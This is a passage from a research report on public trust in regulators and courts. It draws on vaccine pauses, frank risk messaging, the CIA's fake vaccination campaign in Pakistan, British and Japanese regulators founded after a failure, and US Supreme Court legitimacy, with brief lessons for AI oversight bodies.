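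The people with the least trust reacted most, although by the arithmetic in the opening section they have the least to lose. One possible explanation, based on the GM food survey, is that people who were already suspicious of the vaccine saw the pause as confirmation. The "low trust" group also included the lower two-thirds of respondents in each country, many of whom probably had a fair amount of trust.

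In Denmark, where the pause became permanent, researchers surveyed the same people before and after it began. Aarhus University says that 1,491 people answered both times. According to Sciencenews.dk's *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness despite Oxford-AstraZeneca pause*, 89% were willing to be vaccinated in both February and March. The survey asked about COVID-19 vaccination in general, and Danes could expect a different vaccine instead.

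### One vaccine's reputation and another's

The AstraZeneca vaccine itself did worse. AstraZeneca and Pfizer vaccinations had followed the same trend before Italy's suspension. *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* (2022) found that in the three weeks after the suspension, Italians received almost 60 fewer AstraZeneca doses a day per 100,000 inhabitants than the earlier trend implied. That is a 60% shortfall, or about 35,000 doses a day nationwide. The drop was larger and more persistent in regions where people had searched Google more for vaccine side effects, and smaller where COVID-19 was more widespread. Carrieri and colleagues describe the result as a switch to Pfizer, which means much of the loss was to AstraZeneca and not to vaccination overall.

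This seems to conflict with Jain and Lorgelly, who found no loss of AstraZeneca uptake in the countries that paused. Both results can be right if the vaccine became less popular everywhere. Britain never suspended it, but in a survey of 4,896 UK adults reported in King's College London's *Preference for AZ vaccine declines* (2021), fewer people preferred AstraZeneca than a month earlier and more believed it caused clots. Confidence in vaccines overall was still higher than in late 2020. *AstraZeneca suspension increased concern but did not change vaccination intentions in UK*, by the economist David Comerford, found that suspensions abroad worried Britons without changing their vaccination plans. Carrieri and colleagues cite work by the Danish political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and others that tracked eight Western countries daily and found that hesitancy rose partly in response to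 suspensions in other countries.

The episode also affected countries that did not pause, so comparing them with countries that did understates the total loss of confidence. But the comparison does show whether, once the news is out, a single regulator will reduce confidence more by pausing than by carrying on. In Europe, any extra loss from pausing was too small to detect.

### The Johnson & Johnson pause

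On 13 April 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over six cases of a rare clotting disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause on 23 April after reviewing the data.

*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) reports two large online surveys that covered the weeks before, during and after the pause. The share of unvaccinated people who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points per day before the pause and 0.4 points per day during it, then levelled off. The researchers concluded that the pause was unlikely to be a major barrier to vaccination.

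The trend is hard to interpret, however, because the unvaccinated group kept changing. As willing people got their dose and left the group, the hesitant share of those who remained would have risen even if nobody had changed their mind. The share could have levelled off either because hesitant people were becoming willing or because fewer willing people were getting vaccinated. According to a review on PLOS's blog Absolutely Maybe, the pause also coincided with safety concerns at a vaccine factory in Baltimore, and came at a time when the keenest Americans had already had their dose.

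The second survey is more useful here because it asked about trust in the system that monitors vaccine safety. After reading a short description of the pause, 33.9% of respondents said it increased their trust in that system and 40.1% said it made no difference, so at most 26% trusted it less. Their answers depended heavily on whether they trusted the CDC.

| Reaction to the pause | Trusted the CDC | Did not trust the CDC |
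|---|---|---|
| More trust in the safety system | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in the safety system | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More willing to have a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 44.4% | 12.7% |
| Less willing to have a Pfizer or Moderna vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |

(The last two rows cover only people who were unvaccinated.)

The pause seems to have raised trust in the safety system among people who trusted the CDC and lowered it by about the same amount among people who did not. In the first group, the share whose trust rose was 33 points larger than the share whose trust fell. In the second group it was 33 points smaller, so neither group was reacting to the pause alone.

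Respondents were again reporting how their own opinions had changed, a method Graham and Coppock showed to be unreliable. That may be why 48.3% of unvaccinated respondents said the pause made them less willing to have the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43.1% less willing to have the other two, even though the daily surveys found no jump in hesitancy. Fewer than 7% of the people invited took part, so the sample may also be unrepresentative.

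### Does a pause work like an open false alarm?

In the experiments on nuclear power, managers gained trust when they openly shut a plant over a warning that turned out to be false. A vaccine pause is similar, because regulators act publicly on a doubtful signal. But pausing a vaccine during an epidemic leaves some people unprotected, whereas shutting a power station does its neighbours little harm.

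The signal was partly real, since researchers later linked both vaccines to the clotting disorder. Twelve of the 28 countries in Jain and Lorgelly's study restricted AstraZeneca for younger people from April. Someone who thought in March that the pause was overcautious had reason in April to think it was justified.

A pause is also evidence that the regulator takes safety seriously and that the product may be dangerous, so it gives people reason both to trust the regulator and to avoid the product. The nuclear experiments measured only trust in the managers. If they had also measured willingness to live near the plant, the false alarm might have looked less attractive.

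This would explain why demand for AstraZeneca fell sharply in Italy while a third of Americans said a similar pause had raised their trust in the safety system. It also means a regulator can't judge a pause by sales of the product, because Italians who chose Pfizer instead were still relying on the regulator that had approved it.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the false-alarm finding. A short, public and explained pause raised trust among people who already had some, lowered it among people who had little, and did not measurably reduce vaccination overall. It is less clear whether the pause raised trust on balance, because no one seems to have asked the same people about the regulator itself before and after a pause.

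An AI regulator that delayed a model's release would also be giving evidence about the model. The developer would probably lose customers even if the model later passed its tests, and users might turn to a rival's model that nobody had tested as thoroughly. By contrast, Italians who avoided AstraZeneca's vaccine had an alternative that the same regulator had checked.

### Frank warnings: less acceptance, more trust

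Each pause combined an action by regulators with bad news about the vaccine. Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of disclosure alone in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*, by varying only what people read. According to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, more than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, and the researchers registered their plans in advance. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read specific messages that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones.

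Disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make them more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

These results contradict a simple reading of trust asymmetry, in which bad news always lowers trust. Trust in the source rose even though the news was bad for the vaccine. Health authorities want people to get vaccinated, so they have an obvious motive to leave out the drawbacks. Mentioning them anyway is evidence of honesty, much as it was when the disreputable companies in Fennis and Stroebe's experiments announced their own failures.

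Acceptance and trust can therefore conflict, and an agency has to decide which to prioritize. The experiment suggests that leaving out side effects to get people vaccinated quickly is a mistake, since vague messages lowered trust without increasing acceptance. A message that disclosed only good features might do better in the short run, but the authority would then be relying on nobody discovering the rest.

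Lower acceptance is not always a loss. Some people should be less willing to take a vaccine that has a real drawback, and an agency that tells them about it helps them decide. By the standard of calibrated trust, it would be worrying if the public stayed just as willing whatever it learned. But vaccination also protects other people, so one person's reasonable reluctance can still harm the community.

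Frank messages may not always lower vaccine acceptance. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects*, which reports two British experiments from 2021, found that honest messages presenting risks alongside benefits did not reduce people's intention to be vaccinated. Petersen and colleagues' negative messages stressed the drawbacks, which could explain the different results.

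Reassurance also does harm later if events contradict it. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked that either sounded certain or admitted uncertainty. Everyone then read conflicting information. Those who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government and more of their intention to be vaccinated, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. The sample was small, but the researchers assigned people at random and measured the loss after the contradiction, which most studies of transparency leave out.

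People who remained hesitant made similar complaints. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 265 of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 91% blamed communication they could not understand and 61% said key information was missing. However, hesitant people may blame poor communication for a view they already held.

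Many people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines later had one. Joi (2026), in *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, describes research in *The Lancet* that compared 1.1 million people's early attitudes to the vaccines with whether they were later vaccinated. Much of the hesitancy concerned the vaccines' novelty, safety and effectiveness, and it faded as evidence accumulated. The study tracked reluctance about a vaccine rather than trust in an agency, so it shows that doubts about a product can fade quickly but is weaker evidence about lost trust in the agency that vouched for it.

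### When an agency overstates doubt

Events in the United States suggest that an agency does not always earn trust by admitting uncertainty. On 19 November 2025, the CDC changed its public position on vaccines and autism, according to Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026). Its earlier position reflected the broad scientific view that no rigorous evidence links the two, but the new text said that a link could not be ruled out.

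Researchers led by the psychologist Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna tested both versions on 2,989 American adults, with a third group for comparison. The University of Copenhagen (2026) reports that people who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier and were less willing to get them. According to LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna, the researchers think the new message spreads unwarranted doubt and undermines trust in health authorities.

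Like Petersen and colleagues' negative messages, the new text lowered acceptance, but there is no sign that it raised trust. One likely reason is that the drawbacks described in the 2021 experiment were features of the vaccine, whereas the CDC presented a well-studied question as open. Another likely reason is that by late 2025 the CDC answered to a health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had criticised vaccines for years. A warning from the agency therefore no longer went against its apparent interest, and people had less reason to think it honest.

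Böhm advises authorities who communicate uncertainty to explain how it fits into the whole body of research and to give a clear recommendation. For an AI regulator, that would mean saying how likely a danger is and what users should do, because a warning that a model "might" be dangerous would apply to nearly every model.

### The CIA's campaign in Pakistan

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. To confirm this, the agency wanted DNA from children who lived there. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to give hepatitis B vaccinations in the city from March 2011. The workers did not know the real purpose, and the Pakistani health authorities had not agreed to the campaign. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and *The Guardian* revealed the ruse on 11 July.

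The Pakistani Taliban already claimed that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims, and the news made its other accusations more believable. In June 2012 the Taliban issued a religious ruling that cited Afridi as evidence that polio workers could be spies.

*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated the revelation's effect on vaccination by comparing children born before and after it, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties at the 2008 election. Parents in the districts with more support were more likely to hear the Taliban's message and believe it. The 2021 working paper used survey records on 18,795 young children and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer saw it on the child's card.

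For each standard deviation of extra Islamist support, the share of children with a first dose fell by 5.8 percentage points for polio, and by 5.4 points for both measles and the combined diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine. These are relative falls of 12% to 20%. The gap between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support was 23% to 39%. The CIA's campaign had used a different vaccine, so the distrust spread from one programme to the others.

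Other evidence suggests that vaccination fell because parents refused vaccines, not because health workers stopped offering them. The number of vaccination drives changed similarly across districts. Vaccination fell by about three points more for girls than for boys, which fits the rumour that the vaccines would sterilise girls. Parents in districts with strong Islamist support also became less likely to consult a doctor about a sick child and more likely to use informal healers.

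The researchers link each additional standard deviation of Islamist support to 0.83 more polio cases per district, which nearly doubles the average. That estimate is less secure than the vaccination estimates because it includes 2014, after gunmen had begun killing vaccination workers. The vaccination estimates cover only children born up to July 2012, when the attacks started.

The figures describe differences between districts, not a fall in vaccination across Pakistan. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination at each age was much the same before and after the revelation. People there could also have read about the ruse, but fewer people were telling them what to conclude from it. The exposed lie did serious damage where people already distrusted the authorities and an organised opponent used the lie against the authorities. The effects were concentrated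 in districts where many people did not follow or trust mainstream news. It is not possible to tell from the study how much damage the lie would have done without the Taliban's campaign.

The damage in Pakistan was larger and lasted longer than the damage from the vaccine pauses. After the AstraZeneca suspensions, hesitancy rose by four points for about a week. In Pakistani districts with strong Islamist support, children born up to a year after the revelation were still less likely to be vaccinated. The two cases differ in much more than honesty, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse deceit is than precaution. Both gave opponents of vaccination something to use, but only the revelation in Pakistan confirmed that health workers had been serving a hidden purpose.

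The CIA suffered little of the harm from its deception in Pakistan, which fell on health workers who had been deceived themselves and on children who caught polio. The earlier calculation about concealment therefore doesn't fit this case, because it relied on the assumption that whoever hides something also loses trust if it comes out. In January 2013 the deans of twelve leading American public health schools protested to President Obama, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

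An AI testing body could suffer in the same way if another part of government used the body's access to companies' models for spying. Companies and foreign regulators would then have reason to doubt the body's later requests, even if its testers had known nothing about the spying.

Vaccination in Pakistan began to recover. The effect was smaller among children born after mid-2012, even though violence against vaccinators was increasing. From about that time, vaccinators worked with local religious leaders and carried books and videos of religious rulings that endorsed vaccines, which Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest may be one reason for the recovery. If they are right, parents who doubted the health authorities' assurances accepted vaccines again because people they already trusted endorsed vaccination.

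## Two regulators founded after a failure: British food and Japanese nuclear safety

Pakistan's vaccinators had to win parents back on behalf of the same health authorities, but governments sometimes replace the discredited body, as Britain did for food safety in 2000 and Japan did for nuclear safety in 2012. Both countries moved the regulator out of the ministry that promoted the industry and gave the new body unusually strong rules on openness. Today about 60% of Britons who know something about the Food Standards Agency trust it, while 38% of Japanese adults trust the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The two surveys asked different questions of different groups, and the real gap is probably smaller.

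### The ministry that reassured people about beef

British vets identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, which had to both protect consumers and look after the interests of farmers and food companies, handled the response. For ten years ministers told the public that British beef was safe. In 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably passed to people and was causing a fatal brain disease, variant CJD, which has killed 178 people in Britain.

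A public inquiry led by Lord Phillips reported in October 2000 that the government had not lied. Officials had believed the risk to people was remote, and they ran a campaign of reassurance because they feared the public would overreact. The campaign weakened the safety measures. In 1989 the government had banned the most dangerous cattle parts from human food, but it played down the ban's importance, and slaughterhouses were careless about following it.

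The Food Standards Agency began work in April 2000. It is a government department run by a board, not a minister, and it answers to Parliament through health ministers rather than agriculture ministers. The board makes its decisions in meetings open to the public. The law also allows the agency to publish its advice to ministers, so the public may be able to see when a minister ignores it.

### The regulator inside the industry ministry

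Japan's old regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In a 2013 comparison of British and Japanese opinion, Poortinga and Aoyagi summarise two independent investigations of the March 2011 Fukushima disaster, one privately funded and one ordered by Japan's parliament. Both concluded that people, as well as the tsunami, had caused the disaster. Its direct causes were foreseeable, and the operator, government and regulators had neglected basic safety requirements.

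This was a failure to regulate, whereas the British ministry's worst mistake was in what it told people. But the Japanese agency had also been dishonest with the public. In July 2011 the power company Chubu Electric disclosed that the agency had asked it to arrange friendly questions at a 2007 public meeting about the company's Hamaoka plant.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012. Five commissioners run it and decide independently of the ministries that promote nuclear power. Nobody who has worked for a nuclear company in the previous three years can be a commissioner. The authority publishes the papers for its safety reviews and streams the meetings online. Each week, its chair holds a press conference and its officials give two briefings.

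### Comparing the trust figures

The Japanese figures come from the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和７年度原子力施設等防災対策等委託費（原子力規制委員会広報総合評価・分析）事業報告書* (2026), an evaluation of the authority's public communication by the Mitsubishi Research Institute. The institute surveyed 7,100 people online in early 2026. The British trust figure comes from the Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026), and the figures on how well people know the agency come from another of its surveys.

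| | Food Standards Agency | Nuclear Regulation Authority |
|---|---|---|
| What people rated | Trust in it to do its job | Trust in it as a source of information on nuclear power |
| Who answered | Only people who knew something about it | Everyone, including people who had never heard of it |
| Share who trusted it | 60% | 38% |
| Share of the public who knew more than its name | 58% | 21% |
| Share of the public who knew only its name | 32% | 37% |

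Among Japanese people who had at least heard of the authority, 50% trusted it. This figure is fairer to compare with the British 60%, but the comparison is still biased in Britain's favour because the British figure excludes people who know only the agency's name. However, the Japanese survey probably overstated trust in the authority, because respondents had to open and rate its website and read a short statement of its mission and principles before the question about trust.

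Neither body has comparable trust figures going back to its founding. The Food Standards Agency has run surveys since 2001, but it redesigned them completely in 2010 and now uses a newer monthly survey, in which trust was 61% in April 2025 and between 60% and 62% in the first three months of 2026. In Japan, surveys before 2024 covered only people who had heard of its nuclear regulator. Since then, trust has gone from 37.3% to 38.1% in successive years, and distrust from 16.9% to 15.4%. Trust in both bodies has been steady lately, but these figures can't show how quickly either body earned it.

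*Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures* (Poortinga and Aoyagi, 2013) reports that the share of Japanese people who thought existing rules were sufficient to control nuclear power fell from 19% in early 2007 to 9% in July 2011. Trust in the new authority is about four times that 9%, but the difference does not show a large recovery, because believing what a regulator publishes is not the same as thinking the rules are strict enough.

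Answers to a question about which sources people trust most on nuclear matters are a better sign that the new body has escaped some of its predecessor's reputation. Respondents could choose up to three sources. About 32% chose the authority, 10% chose the economy ministry that had housed the old regulator, and 4% chose the power companies, but 44% chose no source. People may also have picked the authority because nuclear safety is its job.

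### Streaming to a small audience

The authority publishes almost everything. Between April 2025 and January 2026 it put 339 videos online, nearly all of them recordings of live meetings, and all but a handful had fewer than 2,000 views. Of the people who had heard of the authority, 9% had ever watched one of its videos and 23% knew that its review meetings were public. In the same group, 38% rated its openness favourably, 13% rated it unfavourably and the rest had no firm view.

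Streaming may still work through the few people who watch. Journalists, campaigners and the companies' rivals can spot and publicize a bad decision, and officials who know this may behave better. Nobody has measured that effect on trust. The effect also depends on officials holding their important discussions in the streamed meetings. In late 2022 it emerged that the authority's staff had privately discussed longer reactor lifetimes with the economy ministry before the commissioners took up the question.

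The authority's audience grows when something goes wrong. In January 2026 the authority discussed misconduct by Chubu Electric, which had understated the earthquake shaking its Hamaoka plant might face. The five most-watched videos of the year all dealt with this case, though the most popular had only 4,740 views.

The survey took place just after that news broke, so it is a rough test of how a company's deception affects trust in its regulator. The deception concerned safety data that the authority was responsible for checking, yet trust in the authority was about the same as a year earlier. Some people may have thought less of it for having been deceived, while others thought more of it for confronting the company. These reactions could have cancelled out, and the yearly surveys wouldn't show it because they question different people each time. An AI regulator could easily be in the same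 position, since it too relies on companies for much of its evidence.

### Why Britain might have done better

One possible reason for the remaining gap is that Britain has had no repeat of its disaster. In the main food scandal since then, in 2013, shops sold horse meat as beef, which cheated customers but did not poison them. Deaths from variant CJD peaked in 2000, the year the agency opened, and then declined. Some of the agency's good reputation may therefore be due to safety measures that the discredited ministry introduced in 1996.

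The Japanese authority has had lapses that resemble its predecessor's failings. In early 2013 one of its senior officials lost his post for giving a power company a draft report about a possible geological fault under its plant. The private talks on reactor lifetimes were a similar lapse. Evidence from earlier sections suggests that people punish such breaches more than technical errors. But few Japanese people follow the authority closely, so it isn't clear how many heard about these lapses.

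The British agency also has results that people can see. It runs a scheme with local councils that scores restaurants and takeaways for hygiene from 0 to 5, and many display the score on the door, so customers can see that somebody has checked the kitchen. The Japanese authority's results are mostly years without a serious accident, which are weak evidence of good regulation. Its most visible decision came in November 2024, when it first refused to let a reactor restart under its new rules. A captured regulator would avoid such a decision, but this one came twelve years after the authority opened.

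General trust in government could also explain much of the gap. The Japanese survey suggests this, because the Mitsubishi researchers also questioned people who had never heard of the authority. Among them, 22% trusted it, 18% distrusted it and 60% had no firm view. They can hardly have been judging its record, since they had only their opinions of government and nuclear power to go on, apart from a look at its website a few minutes earlier. When the researchers asked for reasons, people who distrusted the authority often used words such as "government", "accident" and "lie", while those who trusted it mentioned its independence and expertise.

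Trust in Japan also started from a lower level. Poortinga and Aoyagi found that 32% of Britons in 2005 felt confident that their government regulated nuclear power adequately, while 19% of Japanese people in 2007 thought the rules were sufficient. The questions differ, but Britons who answered both in 2005 gave similar answers to each. So Britons already had more confidence in nuclear regulation before Fukushima, and the Food Standards Agency plays no part in nuclear power.

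The Mitsubishi researchers recommend making the authority better known, because people who have heard of it trust it more. That could help if hearing of the authority makes people trust it, but as in the London police survey, the trust may have come first. Even if everyone who had never heard of the authority came to trust it as much as those who had, overall trust would rise only from 38% to 50%.

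### Forgetting and forgiving

The British case is also older, as thirty years have passed since the 1996 announcement about beef and fifteen since Fukushima. In the 2026 Japanese survey, 51% said their interest in the disaster had faded. According to a poll summary by JAERO, an organisation set up to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy, fewer people called nuclear power "unreliable" in 2021 than in 2017. JAERO thought this was probably because there had been less nuclear news. ERIA, an East Asian policy research institute, reports that trust in nuclear energy falls after accidents but improves in many countries over the following years.

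If trust returns because people stop thinking about a failure, the regulator has not earned it and may lose it quickly when the subject is in the news again. Forgetting also makes trust harder to earn, because a good record can't build much trust among people who don't know the regulator exists. Between 70% and 80% of people had heard of the Japanese authority soon after it opened, but by 2023 the figure was about 40% in the cities that use most of the power and 50% near the plants. Later surveys give higher figures but sampled people differently.

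The British and Japanese cases show that a new regulator can win the trust of a substantial part of the public after its predecessor fails badly. They can't show that replacing the old body caused this, because neither country kept the old regulator running for comparison. Both new bodies also survived, and a fair test would include replacements that governments later abolished. The cases can't show that trust is slower to return than to grow either, because each country changed regulators partway through, so even perfect surveys would be comparing trust in two different institutions.

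### The same people before and after an accident

Slovic's experiment used hypothetical events. Researchers can measure how much trust falls after a real disaster only if they happen to have surveyed people shortly before it. This has happened with at least two nuclear accidents.

The first case is the British survey around Chernobyl in 1986, by Richard Eiser, Russell Spears and Paul Webley. As the section on the 1993 experiment explained, opposition to nuclear power grew only modestly. Poortinga and Aoyagi help explain why by noting that people's attitudes afterwards were closely related to what they blamed for the accident. Some blamed nuclear technology in general, while others blamed the particular reactor, how its staff ran it or the circumstances. People in Britain who blamed a Soviet reactor and its operators could go on feeling safe. The survey can't show whether people's explanations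 shaped their attitudes or the other way round.

In the second case, Visschers and Siegrist (2013), in *How a Nuclear Power Plant Accident Influences Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, surveyed 790 people in Switzerland five months before Fukushima and again directly after it. Trust, acceptance and the perceived benefits of nuclear power all fell, and perceived risk rose. But people's trust in those responsible for nuclear power before the accident strongly influenced their trust afterwards.

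That second finding could hold even if trust fell sharply. Suppose ten people rate their trust from 1 to 10, and after an accident every rating drops by two points. The people who trusted most still trust most, so the earlier ratings predict the later ones perfectly, even though everyone has lost trust. The change in the average shows how far opinion moved. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, measured this change for 463 people who answered a third survey in October 2011, about half a year after the disaster, and describe the average fall in acceptance as moderate. However, acceptance is not the same as trust, and people who stopped answering may have changed their minds more than those who stayed.

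Half a year is also too short to show a recovery. A Dutch study questioned people before Chernobyl and three times after it. Attitudes turned against nuclear power a month after the accident and had softened five months later, but by the end of 1987 they were more hostile than ever. A study that ended after six months would have reported a recovery. The Dutch study also found only a weak link between how much people said their attitudes had changed and how much they had, which is further reason to doubt the surveys that rely on such reports.

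British opinion was even steadier after Fukushima. Jones, Elgueta and Eiser (2015), in *Reconciling nuclear risk*, describe the shift in British polls as fairly muted and temporary. Poortinga and Aoyagi found that the share of Britons who wanted more nuclear power stations rose from 17% in 2010 to 23% in August 2011, although the first survey was face to face and the second was online. They suggest that many Britons thought an earthquake and tsunami unlikely in Britain.

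In Japan, where the accident happened and regulators had failed, the share of respondents who thought the rules were sufficient halved. The two Japanese surveys questioned different people, so they can't be compared exactly with the Swiss panel. But the pattern suggests that a disaster damages trust in the institutions responsible for it much more than trust in similar institutions abroad.

AI regulators probably could not count on the same protection. A Swiss citizen could reason that Switzerland has no tsunamis, and a Briton in 1986 that British reactors were different. But developers often release the same AI model in many countries at once. If a model that American officials had tested caused serious harm in the United States, any Europeans using it would have good reason to ask whether their own regulator had missed the flaw.

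## The US Supreme Court and stored public support

The British and Japanese regulators are too young to show what happens when an institution with generations of goodwill makes a deeply unpopular decision. The US Supreme Court, which first sat in 1790, is a better test. It can't enforce its own rulings, so it relies on politicians to obey them and on voters to object if they don't. Political scientists have therefore studied its public standing for decades, in far more detail than they have studied any regulator's.

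### Measuring support that outlasts a decision

The political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of what an institution does, from diffuse support, which is a more lasting attachment to the institution itself and includes accepting its right to decide. A voter who believes the Court got an important case badly wrong but thinks the losing side should still comply has little specific support for the Court and plenty of diffuse support.

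Stored support, this report's term for diffuse support, can decline. Easton (1975), in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*, expected it to be independent of performance only in the short run. Long discontent could gradually reduce it, and a sudden shock to people's expectations could make it collapse.

James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, two American scholars of courts, worked out how to measure it. A question about approval mostly picks up reactions to recent rulings, so they asked whether people would accept fundamental changes to the Court. Davis and Hitt (2026), in *Supremely Polarizing*, use six statements from this tradition:

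- If the Court made many decisions that people disagreed with, it might be better to do away with it.
- The Court should have less right to decide certain controversial issues.
- The Court gets too mixed up in politics.
- Justices who consistently go against the majority should lose their seats.
- The Court should be less independent and listen more to the people.
- The Court will inevitably get mixed up in politics, so there should be stronger ways to control it.

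People who disagree with these statements have more stored support. Davis and Hitt combine the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where someone neutral on every statement scores 0.5. The questions are supposed to leave out judgments on recent rulings, but the complaint about politics could easily be one.

### Older courts and newer ones

Gibson, Caldeira and Baird (1998), in *On the Legitimacy of National High Courts*, compared public attitudes to the highest courts of 18 countries. They had no long-run surveys, but many of the courts were new, so they compared older courts with newer ones instead. Older courts generally had more stored support. People also tended to give a court credit for rulings they liked without penalising it for rulings they disliked, which is the reverse of trust asymmetry.

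The researchers' explanation is that an older court has had time to satisfy one group after another. A ruling on free speech pleases some people, and a ruling on property pleases others. Support grows if each ruling leaves some goodwill and the disappointments take little away.

But age may not be the cause. Many courts that were new in the 1990s belonged to countries that had recently left dictatorship, where people had good reason to distrust every public body. The comparison also leaves out courts that governments had abolished, perhaps because too few people defended them.

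If the explanation is right, people who dislike a young AI oversight body's first big decision will have little separate reason to accept it.

### Two unpopular rulings

In December 2000 the Court voted five to four in *Bush v. Gore* to stop a recount in Florida, which made George W. Bush president. About half of voters had chosen Al Gore, yet a 2003 study by Gibson, Caldeira and Lester Spence found that the decision did little harm to the Court's stored support.

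Gibson thinks that robes, ceremony and the grand building protect the Court, because each time people hear about a ruling, these symbols remind them that a court differs from a legislature. Davis and Hitt add that Al Gore, the defeated candidate, publicly accepted the decision in Bush v. Gore as final. The Court's rulings in that period did not consistently favour one party.

On 24 June 2022 the Court ruled in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* that the Constitution does not protect a right to abortion, overturning a precedent from 1973. In Gibson's data, reported by the University of Virginia School of Law, 63% of the public disapproved. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *WashU Expert*, Gibson surveyed Americans that July and found a sizeable loss of support for the Court, which had not happened after *Bush v. Gore*.

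Matthew Levendusky and colleagues had better data for measuring change. They used 18 national surveys going back to 2005 and a panel of about 1,200 voters in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, whom they had surveyed repeatedly since the 2020 election campaign. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *'Politicians in Robes'* (2024) reports that the share of Americans with a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the Court fell from 68% in 2019 to 46% in 2022. Democrats became more willing to limit the Court's powers, while Republicans came to see it as more legitimate. Knowledge of the Court and support for democratic values protected it less than they once had.

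Davis and Hitt followed a national panel through six surveys, from May 2022 to April 2024. Democrats' stored support fell by 0.07 between May and June 2022, roughly a quarter of a point on each five-point question. Republicans' scores did not rise to offset this. By April 2024, about three-quarters of panelists in each party scored lower than at the start, though many of the drops were small.

Researchers disagree about when the damage began. Levendusky's team found no real sign of a partisan divide before 2022. Davis and Hitt found a gap of 0.11 between the parties by September 2020, after two bitter fights over appointments to the Court. Democrats' support fell another 0.13 between that survey and May 2022, after the press published a leaked draft of *Dobbs*. So about two-thirds of the fall between 2020 and June 2022 came before the official ruling. Some of that earlier drop may have been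 a reaction to the leak, and some may only reflect a change of survey project.

### Has the support returned?

Approval of the Court fell from 62% in 2000, when Gallup first asked, to 33% in July 2026. *Supreme Court Job Approval Slumps to Record Low* (Jones, 2026) describes the July figure as the lowest in Gallup's series by a significant margin. Approval was 34% in September, according to *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS* (Lotz, 2026).

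A separate series from Marquette Law School gives higher figures, partly because respondents have to choose between approving and disapproving. Conway (2026) breaks the figures down by party in *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*.

| Approve of the Court | February 2025 | May 2025 | January 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 51% | 53% | 44% | 43% |
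| Republicans | 84% | 78% | 78% | 71% |
| Independents | 46% | 43% | 26% | 36% |
| Democrats | 19% | 31% | 17% | 19% |

Each poll covers only about 1,000 people, so small changes within a party mean little. But Republican approval has clearly fallen, and Gallup found a steeper drop, from 79% in 2025 to 58% in 2026. Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026) reports that Gallup attributes the drop to the Court's rulings against President Trump on matters such as tariffs and birthright citizenship. Those rulings won back hardly any Democrats. In theory, a court builds up goodwill by satisfying one group after another, but the Supreme Court has recently disappointed both sides in turn.

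More popular rulings have not raised public support for the Court much either. *Is the Supreme Court veering rightward?* found that the Court's decisions moved back towards public opinion in 2023. In July 2026, majorities agreed with 11 of the 13 rulings Marquette asked about, yet Marquette Today (2026) reported 47% approval of the Court.

There is less evidence on stored support. Gibson's second survey, in 2023, found that the loss of support had lingered. But Gibson thought in *Do the Effects of Unpopular Supreme Court Rulings Linger?* that support might be rebuilding because people who value democracy tend to value courts. Davis and Hitt found that Democrats' support was still well below its old level in December 2024. Public backing for adding justices, a drastic change that stored support should prevent, rose from 42% in 2019 to 53% in September 2026.

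Most Americans still don't want to abolish the Court. In Verasight's *MPSA Omnibus* (2026), 21% of 1,000 adults agreed that it might be better to do away with the Court if it made many unpopular decisions, and 56% disagreed. Among people under 30, 32% agreed, compared with 11% of those aged 65 or over. One survey can't show whether people grow more attached to the Court as they age or whether today's young people, who have only known it as an object of partisan conflict, will remain less attached.

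People also still think others should obey the Court. SSRS's *New Marquette Law School Poll national survey finds a continuing large majority* (2025) reports that 84% of adults said a president must follow its rulings, while half approved of its work. Some Democrats may have been thinking of President Trump rather than the Court, so that share could fall under a president they liked. Still, the Court has lost much more trust than legitimacy.

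### Does stored support depend on agreeing with the decisions?

Gibson and his colleagues have long argued that approval has little effect on stored support. In 2014 Gibson and Michael Nelson wrote that any direct link between the two was "at best, a small one". *Devolving Dobbs* (2025), a study of state high courts and abortion, provides some evidence for this view, since rulings changed people's approval but not their stored support.

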